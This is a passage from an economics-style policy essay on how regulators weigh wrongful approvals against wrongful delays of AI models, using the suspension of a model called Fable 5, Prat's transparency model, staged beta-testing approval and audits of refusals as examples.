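The usual explanation for the FDA's excessive caution is that nobody notices the people whom a delayed drug would have saved. People did notice the loss of Fable 5. Anthropic described it as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", who lost it overnight, and the experts' open letter followed within two days. Withdrawing a popular AI model is therefore more like closing the Sturgis formula plant than refusing a drug, because people know what they are missing and whom to blame.

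A delay before launch is harder for users to notice. They had never tried GPT-5.6, so most could not say what they lost during the preview. But OpenAI could, so officials should expect at least some blame for almost any delay to a leading company's model. Small developers may be in a weaker position to object, as may people who would benefit from a model that no company decides to build.

Even a short delay can matter in this market. CNBC reported that Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable 5 by 17 July, 38 days after Fable 5's release. Fable 5 had been offline for half of those 38 days.

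The least visible losses probably come from the safeguards. Suppose that one programming request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter stops 99% of malicious requests and 2% of harmless ones. It will block about 200 harmless requests for every malicious one. That may be worthwhile if the malicious request could shut down a hospital. But each blocked user loses only a few minutes, and in Fable 5's case gets an answer from a weaker model, so few will complain to an official. A government under pressure to end a suspension can satisfy almost everyone by asking for a stricter filter, and the lasting losses will attract much less attention than the suspension did.

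### When the possible harm is catastrophic

On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model could do great damage in the wrong hands. Security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

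If a wrongful approval could do 99 times as much damage as a wrongful delay, the public's threshold would be 1%. In the earlier example, officials using that threshold would have blocked Fable 5 before launch, when the chance of weak safeguards was 5%, and kept it offline even after CAISI's test reduced the chance to 2%. The real officials did not block the launch or keep the model offline after the test. Either they thought the danger was much less likely than in the example, or they did not act on the comparison with nuclear weapons.

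A huge potential harm also justifies suspending a model only to the extent that the suspension would prevent it. Suppose an attack would do 10,000 times as much damage as a needless suspension. If attackers could use only this model, officials should suspend it whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 0.01%. But if most attackers would switch to another model, and the suspension would prevent only one attack in 1,000, then suspending a dangerous model would prevent, on average, only ten times as much damage as a needless suspension causes. The threshold then rises to about 9%. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models therefore matters a great deal, and officials who disagreed with it needed to say what Fable 5 could do that the others could not.

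Carpenter and Ezell warn against letting an imagined catastrophe automatically justify the most restrictive response, because people would also act to limit the damage. Some of those people would use the same models to defend against hacking. The experts who wrote to the government argued that the suspension had taken the best tools away from defenders. If they were right, a wrongful delay could leave serious flaws unrepaired, and the public's loss would be much larger than the inconvenience to Anthropic's customers.

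## Rules that change which mistakes officials answer for

The officials who restricted AI models in 2026 answered mainly to whoever was in a position to complain. Some existing government rules affect this a little. Review deadlines make delay more visible, longer terms of office make an official's next job a less pressing concern, and cooling-off periods limit what former officials can do in their new jobs. None of these rules makes an official weigh wrongful approvals against wrongful delays as the public would. Four other designs come closer, each by changing a different part of the blame-weighted threshold, p < bD / (bD + aH). Here a and b are the chances of blame for a wrongful approval and a wrongful delay, and H and D are the damage each does.

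| Design | What it changes | Evidence | New distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | a and b | Theory, with indirect evidence from investment funds and FDA panels | Officials say what an able official would be expected to say |
| Staged approval with withdrawal | H, and later p | Theory, though financial regulators already use a version | Firms make withdrawal expensive |
| Separate testers and investigators | Mostly a | Some field evidence, from bank supervision | Investigators study disasters and ignore delays |
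| Audits of refusals and delays | b | Field use for benefit claims, theory for safety decisions | Officials put their effort where auditors look |

### Publishing outcomes and publishing decisions

Nobody can blame an official for a mistake that stays secret, so publication is the most direct way to change *a* and *b*. However, *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that publishing the outcome of a decision and publishing the decision itself can have opposite effects. In the model, an expert has some private evidence about which choice is right and wants to appear competent, but does not know their own ability.

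Prat illustrates this with an example that translates easily to AI testing. Suppose half of all models are dangerous and half of all testers are able. Able testers always spot a dangerous model, but they also raise a false alarm about half of the safe ones. Less able testers are just guessing. If outsiders see both the tester's recommendation and what later happened, and believe that testers report what they find, Bayes' rule gives these chances that the tester is able:

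| Recommendation | Model turns out dangerous | Model turns out safe |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| No warning | 0 | 1/2 |

A tester never looks worse for warning than for staying silent, and sometimes looks much better, so a tester who found nothing will warn anyway. Once every tester does this, the warnings are right only half the time, and outsiders learn nothing from them about the model or the tester.

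If outsiders learn only whether the tester was right, and not what the tester recommended, the best way for testers to look able is to be right as often as possible. A tester who was right has a 3/5 chance of being able, compared with 1/3 for one who was wrong. Testers therefore follow their evidence and are right 5/8 of the time.

Testers in this example are too cautious because able testers stand out by spotting danger. If they stood out by recognising safe models instead, all testers would clear every model. The bias disappears if neither finding is much better evidence of ability than the other. Here, testers would report honestly in full view if the able ones raised false alarms about no more than a quarter of safe models.

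Prat concludes that governments should not reveal a decision, or the intention to make one, before people can see its consequences. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, lets citizens see the working papers behind a public decision only after officials have implemented it. Revealing the decision as well is safer when its consequences are easier to observe, because an official who does what people expect despite the evidence is then more likely to get caught.

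A safety agency can't hide whether a product is on the market, but it can choose when to reveal what each tester advised. Individual recommendations could stay confidential until there is some experience with the product. The decider's reasons can't be withheld in the same way, because a firm needs to know why it was refused in order to appeal. Raw test results are part of the evidence, rather than a decision or an outcome, and outsiders who can see them can check whether the recommendation follows. By this reasoning, CAISI could publish its measurements at once and name the people who interpreted them much later, or never.

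Refusals are the hardest case because their consequences are usually invisible. If an agency publishes only its refusals, officials can conform without much risk of exposure. A later review that estimates what a refused product would have done gives outsiders some idea of the outcome and raises b.

*Costly transparency* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2012) shows that even publishing outcomes can make decisions worse when one mistake is more harmful than the other. An official who is judged by how often they are right will choose whatever is most likely to be right. Suppose a product has a 30% chance of being harmful, and a wrongful approval does 9 units of damage while a wrongful delay does 1. Approval will be right 70% of the time, but its expected damage is 2.7 units, compared with 0.7 for refusal. The official approves, and would do so at any risk below 50%, although approval is better for the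 public only when the risk is below 10%. A published record of mistakes therefore needs to show how much damage each one did.

Publication also affects where officials put their effort. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson 2007) models an agency whose overseer, such as a court, can veto its rules but can see only some of its work. Oversight improves the rules, but the agency does too much of the work the overseer can see and too little of the rest. Similarly, an AI tester who publishes reports might run more of the standard tests that fill a results table and spend less time on open-ended attempts to break the model. The agency in the paper's model has no reason to hide its work, so forcing it to disclose more achieves little. A more expert overseer or easier ways to disclose would help.

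There is little field evidence for any of this. Prat points to an older finding that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors watch pension funds more closely. Pension clients hear managers explain their strategy, while mutual fund clients mostly look at returns. This fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways. Recommendations improved after the FDA switched to simultaneous voting, but this is also weak evidence, because the switch hid votes only from fellow panellists, and only until everyone had voted.

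### Approving in stages

A regulator who can withdraw a product later can afford to approve it on weaker evidence. Suppose a product would be on sale for ten years. If it is harmless, it benefits the public by 1 unit a year, and if it is harmful, it does 9 units of damage a year. Without withdrawal, D is 10 and H is 90, so the threshold is 10%. Now suppose that one year of use reveals whether the product is harmful, and that withdrawing it costs k. A wrongful approval then does only 9 + k units of damage, and the regulator should approve when:

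p < 10 / (19 + k)

The threshold rises to about 53% if withdrawal adds no loss, but only to 25% if it adds a loss of 21 units. If the added loss is 81 units, withdrawal is as bad as leaving the harmful product on sale for the other nine years, and the threshold returns to 10%.

This is a simple case of the model in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023). The regulator cares only about public welfare, and nobody learns a product's true effect until people use it. In this model, the regulator should block a product in advance only if its expected effect is harmful and undoing the approval would be expensive enough. The case for trying a product is stronger when it will last longer or its effects are more uncertain, because the information is then worth more.

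Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add testing before launch and the threat of lawsuits after it. A product is either good or bad, and evidence about it arrives gradually. The firm pays for the tests before launch, and their results are public. It earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would launch at once and never withdraw. An ideal regulator would use three cut-offs for the probability that the product is good. Testing stops if the probability falls to the lowest cut-off. The product goes on sale if the probability reaches the highest, and is withdrawn if it later falls to the middle one.

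A regulator can therefore be right to keep a product on the market with evidence that would not have been good enough to launch it. Suppose a product needs a 90% chance of being good to launch, and is withdrawn only if that chance falls below 40%. If new evidence puts the chance at 60%, the regulator should leave it on sale, because continued use provides more evidence and withdrawal in this model is final. So having different standards for certifying an aircraft and grounding it isn't proof of deference, and the FAA's mistake with the 737 MAX was in estimating the risk rather than in using two standards.

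The right mix of rules depends on how much a good product benefits people who don't pay the firm for it. If these outside benefits are small, firms test too many doubtful products hoping for a profit, and the regulator should discourage this by making them liable for damage. If the benefits are large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, firms test too little, and the regulator should drop liability and be more lenient about both approval and withdrawal. Henry and colleagues observe that actual rules roughly follow this pattern, with liability important for ordinary products and aircraft but rare for drugs. This comparison covers only a few industries and doesn't test the model.

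*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) is the most direct application to AI. In its model, developers are more optimistic about their products than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic they are. That makes liability unreliable, since a developer who is sure that nothing will go wrong expects to pay nothing. Liability is weaker still if the damage could exceed what the developer can pay.

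The best policy in this model has two stages. If the expected benefits of an AI system exceed its expected harm, the regulator permits full release. Otherwise the regulator requires *beta testing*, which means releasing the system to a limited group of users. The results then determine whether the system goes to everyone or comes off the market. The ideal number of test users is:

κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

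N is the population, and κ is the number of test users that would certainly reveal the risks. α, between 0 and 1, describes how the chance of revealing them grows with the number of test users. Λ is the value per person of what the test might reveal, divided by the expected net harm of giving the system to one test user. If N is 1 million, κ is 10,000, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.01, the regulator should allow 2,500 test users, which gives a 50% chance of revealing the risks. If the expected net harm per test user were half as large, Λ would double and the regulator should allow the full 10,000.

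Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 as an example of this kind of testing. But the release was a poor test of misuse because the users were organisations that wanted to repair their own software. A trial among banks and power companies can show whether a model is useful and reliable, but not what criminals would do with it.

Since Britain introduced *sandboxes* in 2015, more than 50 financial regulators have adopted them to let firms try new products on a limited number of customers. This shows that staged approval is practical, but it isn't evidence that staging makes officials less biased. In the models of staged approval, regulators have no careers to protect. A real official who withdraws a product draws attention to the earlier approval, and may leave the product on sale to avoid that, much as bank supervisors put off acting against troubled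 banks. Calling the first stage a trial should help, because a failed trial is less embarrassing than a failed approval.

### How firms respond

Firms can make withdrawal more expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that Facebook would make a later break-up costlier by integrating its platform with WhatsApp, which it had bought with regulators' approval. An AI developer could get a similar advantage by building its model into as many other companies' products as possible before the trial ends. Capping the number of users during the trial limits this, which is another argument for beta testing.

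The threat of having an approval withdrawn can also stop a firm from launching a product the public would want. Ottaviani and Wickelgren propose compensating the firm or promising not to review the product again. A promise not to review is easier to keep than a promise to be lenient, because outsiders can see whether a regulator has reversed an approval but not what standard it applied. But some firms behave better when they know a review is coming.

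*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a regulator that can act only after a product is on sale and is too cautious because it cares about consumers and ignores profits. The government can correct this with fines that go to consumers, limits on the regulator's investigation budget, and limits on bans without proof of harm. The fines give the regulator a reason to keep a profitable product on sale. When the expected harm is small, the main correction is a smaller budget. When it is very large, the regulator needs the highest possible fines, enough money to investigate, and the power to ban a product without proof.

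But whenever these tools correct the regulator's bias, the firm itself stops looking for harm. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a firm that reveals harm only gets fined. If the regulator bans such products, evidence can prevent a ban, but the fine then takes all the firm's profit. To get firms to investigate, the government has to leave the regulator somewhat biased. This matters for AI because developers know their models best and do much of the testing.

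### When a release cannot be undone

A developer can switch off a model that people use over the internet, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but not the copies people run themselves once it has published the model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats such a release as irrevocable and suggests opening access in steps, starting with researchers or approved users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists release to limited groups as one way to reduce risk.

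In the ten-year example, the threshold for an irreversible release stays at 10%, however quickly people discover the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues get a similarly simple rule for this case, which is to allow a release if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and otherwise forbid it. Their model leaves no room for a trial here because it represents irreversibility by giving the later period no weight. In practice, a developer can offer an AI model online for some months before publishing its weights. The online stage is reversible, and what people learn from it is especially valuable because the weights can't be withdrawn once they are published.

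Waiting also does harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models a period in which defenders get an open-weight AI model before everyone else. The faster attackers find substitutes, the closer the advantage of this head start gets to zero. If the head start is the only benefit and waiting always does some harm, the best length for the period also shrinks to zero. The paper recommends ending the period when defenders reach specific milestones, such as tested patches. An official who has to name the milestones in advance can't easily extend a delay just to avoid blame.

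### Separating the investigator from the approver

An official who approved a product is a poor choice to investigate its failure. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, which the FAA can reject. The board can't certify or ground an aircraft, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. Such a body raises *a* in the formula because it makes people more likely to learn that officials approved something they should have refused.

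Accident investigators are useful where an agency has been too lenient, but they never investigate the harm from approving an aircraft too late. Suppose officials expect to be blamed for half of each kind of mistake, so that their threshold for refusing approval matches the public's, at 10%. If investigators raise the chance of blame for a wrongful approval to 90% and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 5.8%. Such investigators would have improved savings and loan supervision in the 1980s but could have made the FDA of the early 1970s even slower.

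*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an AI approval agency modelled on the FAA. Developers would need permission before training a large model, and would then agree with the regulator on requirements and on experiments to show that the model met them. As evidence that the FAA's process works, the report cites only two fatalities in American commercial aviation after 2010. That figure excludes the 346 people who died on two aircraft of an FAA-certified type in Indonesia and Ethiopia. It also can't separate the effect of certification from that of independent investigators, pilot training or the airlines' own caution.

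Other proposals have one body test models before release and another decide whether to approve them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the testing to government AI institutes or other independent bodies and the decision to a regulator. If the results were not good enough, the regulator could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. A tester like UK AISI would become part of an approval system but would have no veto. Like other testers who don't make the final decision, it might warn too readily.

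The Federation of American Scientists proposes an outside check on the NSA's classified test. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluations, but government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and government contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

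However, the centres depend on the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about losing its next contract, much as UK AISI might worry about losing access to the next model. The arrangement would be safer if the centres chose their own tests and reported disagreements to Congress as well as to the NSA.

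The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get new models early. This would limit political control over access more than a second assessor would, because outsiders could check each list of partners against the criteria.

The best field evidence for a second assessor comes from American banking, where federal supervisors downgraded banks that state supervisors had rated more generously. The research centres would have their own staff, as the federal supervisors did, but not the federal supervisors' power to change the rating.

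### Auditing refusals as well as approvals

If officials rarely answer for wrongful delays, an agency could have people who took no part in the decisions re-examine a random sample of refusals and long reviews, and include the results in officials' evaluations. This would hold officials accountable for wrongful delays more precisely than a review deadline does, because it counts only the delays that were mistakes.

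Auditors would have to examine a large sample of cases. Suppose officials expect blame for 90% of wrongful approvals and 10% of wrongful delays. To raise the figure for delays to 90%, auditors would have to find about 89% of the wrongful delays that nobody now notices. If they examined only one case in ten, the penalty for each mistake they found would have to be about nine times as severe as usual, which no civil service is likely to accept. Reducing the blame for honest wrongful approvals would also narrow the gap, and might be easier.

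Delays are easier to audit than refusals. Once an agency has approved a product, auditors can measure its benefits and work out how much harm the delay did, as Gieringer did for the heart drug timolol. For a refused AI model, they could look at a rival model of similar ability that anyone can download, much as researchers use a refused drug's record abroad. If the rival circulates for months without causing serious harm, the case for the refusal looks weaker.

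Judging individual officials this way is risky because serious harm is rare. Suppose a careful reviewer approves 20 products a year, each with a 2% chance of turning out harmful, and a careless one approves 20 with a 4% chance. The careful reviewer has a 67% chance of a year without a wrongful approval, and the careless one has a 44% chance. An agency would need many years of results to tell them apart. Agencies could instead score whole teams, or have auditors judge whether each decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Such audits give officials a reason to write refusals that read well, as Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson would predict. A score based on figures that officials report themselves would be worse, as China's accident ceilings showed.

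The U.S. Labor Department already has states reinvestigate random samples of both denied and paid unemployment insurance claims. But these audits measure the performance of states rather than individual officials, and investigators can usually establish afterwards whether someone qualified for a benefit. Among safety agencies, the nearest example is the GAO's 1980 study of the FDA, which measured how long drug reviews took and examined why. It did not judge whether each delay was a mistake or hold any reviewer responsible.

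An audit of the Fable 5 suspension could start by establishing when CAISI's testers concluded that the safeguards were strong. If they reached that conclusion well before 30 June, the officials who kept the controls in place would have to explain the delay.
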